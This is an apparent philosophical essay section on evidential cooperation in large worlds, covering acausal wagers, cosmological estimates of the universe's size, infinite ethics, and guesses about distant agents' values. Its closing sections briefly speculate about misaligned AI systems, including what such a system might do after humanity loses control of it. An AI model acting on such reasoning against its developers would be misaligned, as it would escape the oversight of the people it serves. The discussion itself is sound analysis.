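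The principle behind the wager still sets no minimum probability. Someone who accepts the wager at 20% but rejects it at one in a trillion needs a further rule. She might ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. She might instead hold that the total value of saving lives has an upper limit, which would cap the stakes under EDT. But such a limit would also weaken the universalist concern for distant regions that gave her a reason to consider ECL.

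High stakes can also support betting against acausal influence. Someone might argue that if her choices indicate what happens across a vast universe, she has no idea whether their total effect is good or bad. She might conclude that, since she can make sensible decisions only if acausal influence isn't real, she should act as if it isn't. Defenders of the wager on acausal influence reply that if she always assumed her choices were easy to evaluate, she would have to accept many other uncomfortable wagers. That seems right, but she still wouldn't know what effects her choices have.

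### Wagers on the other assumptions

Treutlein (2018), in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, outlines three similar wagers for the hypothesis that ECL should change what people do, one for each uncertain assumption ECL depends on. These assumptions are that some non-causal decision theory is right, that the universe contains very many agents, and that one's choices are evidence about what agents with different values do.

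Oesterheld briefly applies the argument to the size of the universe. If you think there is a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, you should choose mostly with that possibility in mind, because your decisions matter far more if they do. A suffering reducer who turns out to be alone loses at most her dollar by sharing it, so with the earlier figures a 10% chance of a million agents is about enough to justify sharing. But the bet depends on her values. Oesterheld notes that someone who cares about average welfare might bet on a small universe, where she has more influence.

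If she is unsure of more than one assumption, the probabilities multiply. If she gives a 10% chance to EDT and, independently, a 10% chance to a universe with a million agents, she has a 1% chance of gaining about $9, so she should keep her dollar. With a billion agents, she has a 1% chance of gaining about $10,000, so she should share the dollar.

A bet on correlation with agents who hold other values is different, because the potential loss also grows with the number of agents. Suppose the suffering reducer considers two extreme possibilities. In the first, all million agents choose as she does. If they share, 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, goes to reducing suffering. If they keep their dollars, the 10,000 suffering reducers spend $10,000 on it, so sharing is better by $20,000. In the second, only the suffering reducers choose as she does. If they share, spending on reducing suffering falls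 from $10,000 to $300, a loss of $9,700.

Under EDT, she should therefore share if she thinks the first possibility is at least about half as likely as the second. A universe a thousand times larger would multiply both the gain and the loss by a thousand, so this threshold would stay the same. High stakes can give someone a reason to act on a decision theory she doubts, but here she needs an opinion about whether agents who reason as she does tend to want what she wants.

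## Counting agents in a very large or infinite universe

The weaker the suffering reducer's influence on each distant agent, the more agents must exist for cooperating to be worthwhile. In the model of a million agents, she needed about 94,000, but if her influence were a thousand times weaker, she would need about 94 million. Humans know of only one civilisation, so the argument that enough correlated agents exist depends on physics.

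### The size of space

Cosmologists usually assume that space has the same average curvature everywhere, which leaves three possible geometries. A closed universe curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, so its volume is finite. A flat or open universe is infinite if it has the simplest shape its geometry allows.

Cosmologists measure the curvature of space using a pattern of known size that sound waves in the early universe left in the radiation surviving from that time and in the spacing of galaxies. How large the pattern looks from Earth depends on the curvature of the space in between. In 2011, Eiichiro Komatsu and colleagues combined measurements of this kind with observations of exploding stars and estimated the curvature parameter at −0.0057, give or take about 0.007. The parameter is zero for a flat universe, negative for a closed one and positive for an open one, so the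 result is compatible with all three.

Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009), in *How flat can you get?*, estimated the probability that the universe is infinite given such data. They started by giving each of the three geometries a probability of one third. Two of the three are infinite, so the starting probability of an infinite universe was 67%. The data left it at 67% or raised it to as much as 98%, depending on what they had assumed about the likely amount of curvature.

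They also count a universe as flat if its curvature parameter is within 0.00001 of zero, because nobody could measure the difference. Such a universe could still be closed and therefore finite, so some of the universes they count as infinite are not. By their formula, a closed universe of this kind would contain roughly four million regions the size of our observable universe.

For closed universes, they found that space must hold at least about five such regions, with 99% confidence. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size of the Universe*, raised the minimum to 251 by averaging over nine models, three of them flat. Under their more cautious assumption, the flat models received 46% of the probability, which leaves less for small closed universes. Without the averaging, the same data gave a minimum of about 30. Most of the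 increase therefore comes from treating exact flatness as a serious possibility, and someone who finds it implausible should use the figure of 30.

Even with better telescopes, we may never learn whether space is infinite. Matter is spread slightly unevenly, so the curvature we measure differs a little from the true average. Vardanyan and colleagues calculate that if the curvature parameter is smaller than about 0.0001, we could not determine the right geometry from any amount of data.

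ECL needs only a universe with enough agents, which doesn't have to be infinite. Ord puts the number of galaxies in the observable universe at 400 billion, so 251 regions of that size would hold about 100 trillion. How many civilisations they hold depends on how often a galaxy produces one, which nobody knows. We can learn little about this from our own case, because we would find ourselves in a galaxy with a civilisation however rare such galaxies were.

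| Frequency of civilisations | 251 observable universes | Four million observable universes |
|---|---|---|
| **One per million galaxies** | 100 million | 1.6 trillion |
| **One per trillion galaxies** | 100 | 1.6 million |
| **One per 10¹⁸ galaxies** | Probably only ours | One or two |

If only one civilisation in 10,000 takes acausal reasoning seriously, the 100 million in the first row shrink to 10,000, which is too few even with the stronger influences. ECL's supporters disagree about whether a finite universe would contain enough agents. An infinite universe with similar conditions throughout would contain infinitely many civilisations, however rare they were.

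Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which says you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because they make it more likely that you would exist. Nick Bostrom objects with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories against each other, and the philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because one theory implies a trillion times more observers and is therefore almost certainly true. The assumption also causes a problem when combined with EDT. An evidentialist who accepts it counts the extra agents twice, once when she raises the probability of the larger universe and again when she adds up everything her choice is evidence for there.

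### Bubble universes and quantum branches

Space might also contain universes other than ours. On the standard account, the early universe went through a burst of very rapid expansion called inflation. In the version called eternal inflation, inflation never stops everywhere at once. Where it ends, a "bubble" universe such as ours forms, while the space between bubbles keeps expanding and producing more. Oesterheld notes that the bubbles may differ in their physical constants, particles and even number of dimensions. Many may be lifeless, but with infinitely many bubbles, infinitely many could still contain civilisations.

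Eternal inflation is popular among cosmologists, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has observed another bubble, and physicists infer that they exist from models of inflation that fit what we do observe. According to the usual equations, space inside each bubble is open, so a firm finding that our universe is closed would count against the theory. Current measurements show that our universe is very close to flat, which is compatible with it.

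The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is more controversial. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted it, and 18% of the experts in a 2011 survey named it as their favourite. Some critics object mainly that nobody can test whether the other branches exist. That is a reason to ignore the branches in physics, but not much evidence that they don't exist.

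Even if the many-worlds interpretation is right, many of the agents it adds are close copies of ourselves, who have little to offer us. The useful partners would be in branches that split off long ago, such as those where Earth never formed and other life arose instead.

If any one of these theories is right, there are a great many agents. Suppose someone gives infinite space a probability of 67%, eternal inflation 50% and many-worlds 20%. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them are false would be 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 13%. They aren't independent, since eternal inflation would itself make space infinite, so the true figure should be higher. But ignoring the possibility of a large universe would require near-certainty that all three are false, and the true figure would still be far below that.

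A larger universe doesn't always help the case for ECL. Some philosophers hold that every possible world exists. Oesterheld points out that if they are right, everything that can happen would happen somewhere whatever we did, so no act would seem better than any other.

### Small influences on very many agents

With an influence of one percentage point on each of a billion agents, the suffering reducer can expect 10 million more cooperators. This may sound like Pascal's mugging, because the huge number of agents makes up for the tiny influence on each.

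Oesterheld explains the difference with a box of a million balls, each of which independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball you draw probably won't be blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. In a mugging, by contrast, everything depends on one unlikely event.

The argument requires the influences to be largely independent. Suppose each of the billion agents has a 1% chance of being someone whose choice follows the suffering reducer's. If these chances are independent, the number who follow her will almost certainly be within 10,000 of 10 million. But if a single roll of a hundred-sided die determined whether all the agents follow her or none do, there would be a 99% chance that none do, even though each agent's chance would still be 1%.

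| How the influences are related | Chance of a large effect | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent, 1% each** | Almost certain | About 10 million more cooperators |
| **10% chance that she has a 10% influence on each, otherwise none** | 10% | About 100 million |
| **1% chance that everyone follows her, otherwise nobody** | 1% | One billion |

The expected number is 10 million in every row. She faces a long-shot bet only in the last row, and even there the odds are much better than in the usual versions of Pascal's mugging. If the 1% were one in a trillion, adding more agents would make the prize larger but would not improve her chance of getting it.

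Whether an agent's influences on distant agents are independent depends on the source of her doubt about them. A distant agent's mood or upbringing affects only that agent, so doubts about such things average out over a large population. Other doubts apply to every agent. If causal decision theory is correct, none of the correlations gives her a reason to act, and if agents who consider the same abstract question don't tend to reach the same answer, most of the correlations don't exist.

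ECL's supporters accept that it would be a Pascal's mugging for an agent who thought she had a tiny chance of influencing everyone and was otherwise almost sure she influenced only her exact copies. They think only someone very confident in CDT would believe this, but that seems too quick. Someone who fully accepts EDT could still think, as Buhler does, that decisions correlate only between agents who are extremely alike. Her doubt would apply to all the distant agents at once, so adding more of them would not reduce it. However, ECL would be a mugging for her only if she thought the chance that she was wrong was tiny. At 10% or 20%, she would face an ordinary risk.

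The same reasoning makes other actions with a small chance of success look less risky. Suppose one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and a woman's decision to vote is evidence of a trillion extra votes in separate elections across the universe. Those votes would be expected to decide about 100,000 elections. Whether that does good depends on judgements the voters may share, such as which policies work. If she is wrong, they probably are too, and the number of votes makes harm as reliable as it would have made the benefit had she been right.

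### When the total is infinite

All these calculations assume a finite number of agents. Now suppose that infinitely many copies of an agent each choose between $1 and $2 for a value they share. The total is infinite either way. In standard arithmetic the two infinities are the same size, because every dollar in the first total can be matched with a dollar in the second, with none left over. An EDT agent who expects all her copies to choose as she does therefore gains nothing by taking $2. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether everyone defects for $1 or cooperates for $10.

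If there are infinitely many agents, even the claim that 1% of them are suffering reducers becomes unclear, and the condition for cooperating depends on that fraction. One in every hundred whole numbers is a multiple of 100, but those multiples can be paired one-to-one with all the other whole numbers, with none left over. Likewise, if there are infinitely many suffering reducers and infinitely many agents with other values, counting them cannot show that suffering reducers make up 1% rather than 50%.

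One remedy is to add up value inside a region and let the region grow. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed such a rule in 1997, and Frank Arntzenius proposed a version for uncertain outcomes in 2014. One option is better than another if its total is higher in every region above a certain size. Taking $2 then beats taking $1, because the total is twice as large in every region that contains a copy. The rule also lets "1% of agents" mean that the fraction of agents in a region approaches 1% as the region grows.

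But the verdict depends on where people are. Imagine infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, spread out so that every large region contains two happy people for each unhappy one. The total rises as the region grows. If the same people moved until the ratio was reversed, the total would fall, although nobody's life had become better or worse. It is also hard to see how a region could grow from one quantum branch into another.

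A second remedy weights each agent by the length of the shortest computer program that picks that agent out from everything else in the universe. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the weights of infinitely many agents add up to a finite number, and giving each copy $2 is worth twice as much as giving each copy $1. The choice of programming language affects the weights. Holden Karnofsky thinks this may be the best available approach but admits that it is arbitrary.

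This remedy also fits badly with universalist values because it gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose the art lover's region takes seven more bits to specify than the suffering reducer's. Each unit of suffering prevented there then counts 1/128 as much, so the 100 units he could prevent are worth about 0.78. The suffering reducer would give up 1 unit to get them, so cooperating would no longer be worth it even if he were certain to follow her.

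A third remedy, which Bostrom has examined, uses hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers of different sizes that behave much like ordinary ones, so that twice an infinite number is larger than the number itself. To compare two options, one adds up the agents' values in some order under each option and compares the running totals. If each copy gets $1 under one option and $2 under the other, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on for the first and 2, 4, 6 and so on for the second, so the second is always ahead. The method has difficulty when neither option stays ahead. If values alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Whether this counts as 1 or as 0 depends on a technical choice in how one constructs the hyperreals, and nothing about the universe determines that choice.

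Under all three remedies, $2 is better than $1, and there is still a case for ECL wherever helping others clearly produces more in each region. Bostrom also discusses a causal approach, in which an agent judges an act only by the value it causes. Her causal effects are finite, so the sums are too, but the art lover's actions would no longer count in favour of cooperating, and the case for ECL would disappear. A committed evidentialist has little reason to accept this approach, since it brings back the restriction to causal effects that she rejected when choosing a decision theory.

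Supporters of ECL reply that infinity is a problem for everyone, whatever decision theory they follow. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, saving a drowning child changes neither total. That is true for anyone who ranks acts by the total value of the universe, but a CDT agent can easily avoid the problem. Everything outside her causal reach is the same whether or not she saves the child, so she can ignore what the two outcomes share and compare the finite difference that is left. Anders Sandberg and David Manheim argued in 2021 that current physics puts a finite limit on the value our decisions can affect.

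The EDT agent can't do the same, because for her the two universes differ in infinitely many places. She has to adopt one of the remedies and make the arbitrary choices it requires. The CDT agent can face the problem too, since she may give some probability to physics on which her acts have infinitely many effects. But she faces it only in unlikely cases, while an EDT agent in an infinite universe faces it in every decision. Infinity is therefore a greater problem for ECL than the reply suggests.

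Oesterheld expects that a solution will preserve most of the conclusions drawn from finite cases. This is plausible when every region gains. It is less certain for the usual case in ECL, where the suffering reducer's region loses something and the art lover's gains, because the verdict then depends on how the two regions compare.

### Acausal effects that nobody can foresee

A large universe may also contain agents far stranger than art lovers. The suffering reducer's choice may also be evidence about what they do, in ways she has never imagined and with results that could be very good or very bad. The effects she knows about might then be a tiny part of the total. Philosophers would call her clueless if she has no good grounds for thinking that the unknown effects are more likely to be good than bad, or for treating the two as evenly balanced.

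ECL's supporters answer that this worry applies to everything we do. If acausal influence is real, someone who ignores ECL and works on farm animal welfare also has unknown influence on strange agents. They add that it would be odd to expect the unknown effects to cancel out when we attend to ordinary consequences but not when we attend to acausal ones.

They are right that ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the problem. But the reply shows only that the problem is no worse for ECL than for other projects. A suffering reducer deciding whether to give up her unit still has no answer if the unknown effects are much larger than the known ones and she can't tell whether they are good or bad.

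Believing mostly in CDT doesn't help either, as a commenter on this reply shows with illustrative numbers. Suppose an altruist gives acausal influence a 10% probability of being real. If it is real, she can say only that the expected value of some act is between −5×10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. If it isn't, the act has an expected value of 10²⁰. If a life saved counts the same under both theories, the combined expected value is between about −5×10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, because the 10²⁰ is too small to matter.

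Her credence in acausal influence would have to be below about 2×10⁻³¹ for the act to be good across the whole range, and hardly anyone could justify a credence that low.

She might instead insist on a single best estimate. The commenter thinks it would be suspicious if that estimate were so close to zero that the ordinary effects decided the matter, because with these numbers the good and bad acausal effects would have to balance to within roughly one part in 10³⁰. Any slight evidence that the acausal effects are good, multiplied across the universe, would outweigh everything she causes directly, so she would have a definite answer based on very little evidence.

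A wide range of possible values is less of a problem when the options share the same unknowns. Suppose cooperating is worth 30 plus some unknown amount, and not cooperating is worth 21 plus the same amount. Even if that amount could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, cooperating is better by 9. Unknown effects cancel, however large they are, if they don't depend on her choice. The effects that remain include whatever she indicates to agents who would respond to cooperation in ways she can't foresee.

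ECL's supporters can argue that if someone cooperates because of ECL, the agents she can most plausibly influence are others who have thought about it and are trying to benefit values besides their own. Their attempts are more likely to help than to harm, as long as they have some idea of what others want. She has no similar assurance about agents whose reasoning she can't describe, and a large enough universe may contain many more of them.

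## What distant agents might want and what acting on it would involve

The suffering reducer can't ask distant agents what they want, and she will never find out whether she helped them. Many people have told Oesterheld that we should therefore stick to our own values. He replies that we can work out which of other agents' values matter here, make educated guesses about them, and favour acts that would be good under many of the guesses.

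### Which of their values count

A distant agent who cares only that he himself never breaks a promise gains nothing from the suffering reducer's help, and neither do the Namuhs, who care only about their own species. Views that focus on the agent's own conduct are common. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2014 survey, 24% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, while 44% chose either deontology, which judges acts by rules, or virtue ethics, which focuses on character. But most people's views are mixed. In the same survey, 68% said they would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and only 8% said they wouldn't. Oesterheld notes that many people who refuse to lie strongly dislike it when others lie. An agent like that wants less lying, which the suffering reducer can help bring about in her own region.

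People also want different things for far-off places than for those close to them. Oesterheld calls these attitudes far values and near values. He expects, for example, that many people who favour legalising cannabis would still feel uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter smoked it regularly. An agent cooperating with a distant agent acts in a region that is far-off to him, so she needs to know what he wants for societies he will never see, rather than how he wants his friends to behave.

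Distant agents' wishes don't have to be moral ones. If an agent would make some sacrifice so that distant civilisations are beautiful or amusing, this counts as much as a wish for justice. Oesterheld argues that considering every value that guides other agents' actions is evidence that they will consider every value that guides one's own.

### What people want for distant societies

Hardly anyone has studied what people want for alien civilisations, so Oesterheld draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to this theory, people think concretely about close things and abstractly about distant ones, whether distant in space, time, social ties or likelihood. If abstract thinking works similarly for every kind of distance, then studies of how people think about the far future are some evidence of how they would think about aliens.

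Trope and Liberman argue that abstract thinking evolved because only the essential features of a distant thing are worth keeping in mind. Any species that plans ahead and forms large societies would probably need this ability too, so Oesterheld expects the theory to apply to many evolved species. This would make the suffering reducer's task easier, because agents who think abstractly care mostly about the central features of a situation, so she could serve their values without knowing the details.

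In a 2013 study, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of cannabis or a large rise in the number of atheists. Participants predicted how caring, moral and competent people would be, how much crime and poverty there would be, and how far the economy and technology would have developed. Only the prediction that people would be more caring and moral was reliably linked to participants' support for the change today. Predictions about crime, poverty and economic development were linked to support in a few cases or not at all.

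If distant agents are like this, the suffering reducer should pay attention to how kind the people in her region are, as well as how much they suffer. But the evidence is weak. The participants may have treated kindness as a sign of welfare, which the study did not ask about. They may also think differently about aliens than about the people of 2050. Findings in social psychology often fail to replicate. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist would also mean different things by a moral society. Oesterheld treats the result as an illustration and doesn't think it should change much of what anyone does now.

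### What evolution might make common

On conventional views of the universe, nearly all agents either evolved or descend from agents that did. One way to guess their values is to take a value that humans hold and ask whether evolution would tend to produce it elsewhere. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as those who can return a favour, because this helps members of a social species cooperate. He is sure that they care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. This method can mislead, because it's easy to invent a reason why a familiar value should have evolved everywhere.

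The suffering reducer needs to know about cooperators in particular, who may differ from their neighbours. People whose values are unusual in their own society have more to gain from cooperation, so they may be more likely to take an interest in it. Oesterheld also looked at surveys of LessWrong, an online community that discusses rationality and decision theory. In 2012 and 2013, members who would take one box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take both by about ten to one. Members were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than the average person in a Western country.

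This is a single community whose members read one another's work, so it provides little evidence about aliens and may not provide much about later human cooperators. Oesterheld compares cooperators to computer users, who were an unusual group with technical skills in 1970 and now include almost everyone. Philosophers as a whole are no more informative, since none of the correlations he reports from the 2014 survey between answers to Newcomb's problem and other views was stronger than 0.15.

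### Near misses and idealised values

Even a good guess about an alien's values might not be enough. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom, and so replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. If alien values are also fragile, the suffering reducer could work hard for an alien and produce nothing the alien wants.

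Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the point, because a universe of repetitive happiness would still be much better than one full of misery, though he admits that this judgement may reflect his own values. His better reply is that Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that must serve the values of one particular species, while the suffering reducer only needs to benefit many cooperators, no matter which. If she tries to create one alien's idea of a good society and gets it slightly wrong, the result may still match another's.

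Whether she does depends on how values are distributed. If they form small clusters with gaps between them, promoting slightly wrong values helps nobody, but if they vary continuously, it helps someone whose values are slightly different. Oesterheld expects something closer to the second. On Earth, many people hold the moral views of the Bible or the Quran, and few hold a mixture. But this is partly a historical accident, and a large enough universe would contain people whose Bible requires fasting during Ramadan. The example makes it likely that almost any combination of values has some holders, but it is weaker evidence that those holders are common, and promoting a value with very few holders would count for little in a compromise.

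Some values may also be easier to serve than others. A person's vision of a good future may depend on many details of human life, while her objection to suffering doesn't. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* gives an example in which ten times as many agents share her view of suffering as share her vision of a good future, but her influence on each of them is half as strong. Work on reducing suffering would then become five times as valuable. If her own goal is to reduce suffering, pursuing it would also be one of the best things she can offer distant agents.

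People can also be mistaken about what they want. Oesterheld imagines a thirsty woman who asks to drink from Steve's glass, not knowing that the water is poisoned. She would withdraw the request if she knew, so Steve should refuse. Similarly, some people who approve of eating meat might change their minds if they knew how farms treat animals. Should the suffering reducer serve the values that distant agents have, or the values they would have after learning and reflecting more?

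Oesterheld answers that she should idealise their values however they would want her to, since she can then expect them to do the same with hers. That seems right in principle, but she cannot ask them. Reflection may not even lead each agent to a single answer. A 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers considered thought experiments affected their judgements.

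An agent is also likely to idealise other agents' values in the direction of her own. Oesterheld is tempted to think that environmentalists would favour intervening in nature if they learned more about how wild animals suffer. But environmentalists could just as easily decide that he would come to love wilderness if he spent enough time in it, and then spread it to other planets on his behalf. He would not accept this as a fair account of his values. He compares this tendency to a mother's belief that everyone would prefer her son to other children if they knew him as well as she does.

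He calls this kind of self-serving reasoning "superrationalizing". *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a draft essay on practical rules for cooperators, uses the word for any case in which someone follows a different rule from the one she thinks she follows. It describes two hypothetical groups. The Straightforwardists have priorities that most cooperators share, so they support whatever obviously benefits many value systems and don't look any further. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and fear that the compromise will overlook them, so they take special care to protect minorities.

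Each group is wrong to hope that others will follow the same rule. The Straightforwardists can safely think crudely only because popular projects suit them, so their carelessness is little evidence about agents in a different position. The Complicatedists take special care only because their own values are at risk. They can also err in the other direction, by putting everything into a popular project and never checking whether they are well placed to help some other rare value. In that case, they have little reason to expect others to make that check for them.

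### Artificial minds

Evolution may be a poor guide to what distant agents value if most powerful agents are artificial. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligent AI eventually, and some will fail to give it the goals they intended. These systems, which Finnveden calls misaligned, could have values very unlike those of any evolved species, and we have no examples to study. Other civilisations may copy brains into software. The copies could be faster and more numerous than the originals, and Oesterheld thinks they would be more willing to adopt non-causal decision theories.

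Like the superintelligent AI in Chi and Aldred's example, these agents might be able to do a great deal for the suffering reducer while she has little influence on them. Finnveden finds it difficult to say whether a given change on Earth would benefit or harm distant misaligned AI systems.

### Acts that many value systems would welcome

Oesterheld recommends two kinds of action to agents who know this little. The first kind requires no knowledge of others' values. For example, the suffering reducer can research ECL, tell others about it, or help leave behind a civilisation that can work out the details later. The second requires only a rough idea of what many agents want, and a compromise should favour widely shared concerns anyway.

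One such action is to make extreme views more pluralistic. Utilitarians care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about other things too. Oesterheld, who is himself mainly a utilitarian, concludes that it would be good to persuade utilitarians to consider more than welfare, though he doesn't know what else they should consider or how much weight to give it.

Oesterheld also suggests spreading values that aren't tied to one group. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues divide morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and find that American liberals rely mainly on the first two while conservatives rely on all five. Oesterheld argues that loyalty and respect for authority usually concern one's own country and leaders, so an alien patriot gains nothing if people on Earth become more patriotic. There are exceptions, such as people who want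 children everywhere to obey their parents. The argument is reasonable, but it implies that distant agents would like people on Earth to have politics much like those of the people who discuss ECL, so it deserves the suspicion that Oesterheld recommends towards idealising.

Another proposal is to encourage moral reflection. Many agents probably want people to think carefully before acting on their values, especially agents who haven't made up their own minds. For example, Oesterheld is unsure how much insect suffering matters and would benefit if more people thought about it. However, people often favour debate because they expect to win it, and they can't all be right. Debate can also harden people's opinions. Whether it would bring human values closer to those of distant cooperators is an open question.

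Cooperators should also avoid contests over whose values prevail, for the same reason that the gun-control charities should redirect their spending. If the suffering reducer campaigns for people to care more about suffering and less about nature, nature lovers elsewhere are probably campaigning for the opposite. Oesterheld thinks she should leave her society's balance of values alone unless it is far from the average among cooperators, in which case all of them would gain from moving it closer.

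*Implications of ECL* applies this argument to factions that compete for influence over the long-term future. Finnveden doubts that the argument changes much in practice, because the most important rivalries, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, aren't mainly about universalist values. He thinks it applies better to people trying to improve the very long-term future, some of whom focus on creating a very good future and others on preventing a very bad one. He thinks each side should help the other when this requires little sacrifice, avoid harming its aims, and choose work somewhat more by skill and somewhat less by values. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people on the other side as about people on his own, so he should give their values at least 10% as much weight.

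Unlike preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, ECL counts only the preferences of cooperators. A compromise usually gives those preferences weight in proportion to the cooperators' power, so a billionaire who cooperates would count for far more than a beggar who does. Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would find this unethical.

### Making peace between others

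The suffering reducer can also help distant agents by ending conflicts that don't involve her. Suppose two groups on Earth face a prisoner's dilemma. Neither is interested in ECL, but their values are equally common among distant cooperators.

| | Group 2 cooperates | Group 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 cooperates** | 2 each (total 4) | Group 1 gets 0, group 2 gets 3 (total 3) |
| **Group 1 defects** | Group 1 gets 3, group 2 gets 0 (total 3) | 1 each (total 2) |

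She may care about neither group's aims, but both have supporters elsewhere, so she should act as if she wanted the total to be as large as possible. Each group that switches from defecting to cooperating adds 1 to the total, so it is worth persuading even one of them. This isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, the total with one cooperator would be 1, less than when both defect, so persuading only one group would do more harm than good.

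Suppose group 1 adopts ECL and also tries to maximise the total. In a single round, it should cooperate whatever group 2 does. But if the game is repeated, group 2 will notice that it can defect and get 3 every time. Group 1 prefers mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 4, so it may sometimes have to punish defection. Oesterheld leaves the best strategy for such games as an open problem.

### Why the argument leads to AI

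Later generations will probably know much more than we do about what distant agents want, and they may decide how to use a large part of the reachable universe. Oesterheld and Finnveden both conclude that the most important thing we can do is influence how these later decision-makers reason. Both expect advanced AI systems to be among them or to shape their actions.

One option is to build an AI system that directly pursues the cooperators' combined values. The system would have to identify the cooperators, infer their goals and combine them. Oesterheld guesses that specifying this is about as hard as specifying human goals. The main drawback of this option is that if the case for ECL is wrong, the system would serve aliens' goals and we would get nothing in return.

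He prefers to give the system human values and make sure it reasons with the right decision theory. It could then work out the compromise itself, correct our mistakes, and stop cooperating if it discovered there was nobody to cooperate with. He thinks work on this may be among the most effective things an altruist can do.

The system's own values still matter under such a compromise. Suppose 1,000 equally powerful civilisations each build an AI system, and all the systems join the compromise. Each civilisation's values have a weight of 1/1,000 in 1,000 regions, which adds up to as much influence as full control of one region. If every civilisation neglected its system's values and ended up with a paperclip maker, the compromise would aim to produce paperclips.

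Finnveden also considers what to do in case humanity loses control of an AI system. A system that took ECL seriously might spare humans or leave them a solar system to live in, as long as some distant agents want young civilisations to survive. It might also trade with other civilisations instead of fighting them. Developers could try to make sure that a misaligned system at least isn't spiteful or unwilling to compromise.

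Another possible conclusion is that human extinction matters less than it seemed, because aliens would eventually use some of the space that humans would have settled. Finnveden thinks the effect is small. He estimates that about a third of the space we could settle first would stay empty without us, and he would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give alien values more than half the weight of our own. On these figures, our extinction would lose all the value of the empty third and at least half the value of the rest, which is at least two-thirds of the total.

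### Estimates of how much it matters

Finnveden, Oesterheld and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have each put numbers on the importance of ECL, but they were measuring different things.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more we should value making misaligned AI behave well towards distant civilisations if we take ECL into account. In his model, we can benefit either our own values or those of a randomly chosen civilisation. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and those of other civilisations, where 1 means we care about their goals as much as our own. Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* to us.

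With ECL, if we help a random civilisation, others are more likely to do so too, and some of that help reaches our values. Let *r* again be our influence on agents who don't share our values, divided by our influence on those who do. A unit of benefit to a random civilisation is then worth

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

This expression appeared in the condition for cooperating in the million-agent model. Dividing it by *f* gives the factor by which ECL raises the value of helping others.

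Finnveden estimates *f* by considering how his own values might turn out. He gives a one-third chance to valuing something simple, such as pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universalist values would share that value. Otherwise he expects to hold complex human values, and would then value a benefit to a typical civilisation at 10% of a benefit to his own values. That makes *f* about 18%. He says he feels "pretty clueless" about *r* and guesses a third. With these estimates, ECL makes the work about 2.5 times as valuable. He expects that with more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10.

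| Value overlap *f* | Worth without ECL | Worth with ECL, *r* = 1/3 | Increase | Worth with ECL, *r* = 1/10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.3 times | 0.55 | 1.1 times |
| **18%** | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.5 times | 0.26 | 1.5 times |
| **2%** | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17 times | 0.12 | 6 times |

The factor is largest for people who would otherwise care least about aliens, and Finnveden says his range relies on the intuition that we would care about them a little anyway. The model also leaves out misaligned AI systems elsewhere. He thinks including them would at most double the value of the work, because they probably don't control many more civilisations than beings with evolved values do, and the case for cooperating with them is weaker. His factor doesn't measure how valuable the work was to begin with, or how its value compares with that of alignment, the attempt to give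 AI systems the values their makers intend.

In conversation, Oesterheld estimated that, for his own choices, acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. The comparison also multiplies the resources of agents who share his values and whose choices he strongly influences. In the earlier square-root model, the best compromise among *m* equally common value systems is worth as much as multiplying everyone's resources by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*². With ten value systems, *r* would have to be between about 0.24 and 0.67 to give his range. With only two, even an *r* of 1 would only double the resources.

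In two emails, Christiano guessed that working out what ECL recommends, and then building a suitable kind of AI, would be about 20% as valuable as building an aligned AI. This was an average, and he saw a reasonable chance that the true figure was close to 0% or 100%. He also guessed that the work was 20% as tractable as alignment. He concluded that an angel revealing all the answers about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as one revealing all the answers about alignment.

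He later said that both 20% figures seemed too low. Their product is 4%, though he had added that work on ECL could be valuable in other ways. If both figures were 30%, the product would be 9%, and if both were 50%, it would be 25%, so a modest correction to each makes a large difference. None of the three estimates is based on evidence about distant agents, and all of them depend on the disputed ratio *r*.

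### Acting early or waiting

Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to later generations. The reason to act now is that we might make mistakes they could not undo. Humanity might build a misaligned AI system that never considers ECL. The people who control an aligned system might not want it to consider ECL. Or the system might share our values but reason badly about such an unfamiliar subject. These dangers matter most if views on decision theory don't converge. If later people or AI systems would reach the right conclusions whatever we do, there is little to gain by acting now.

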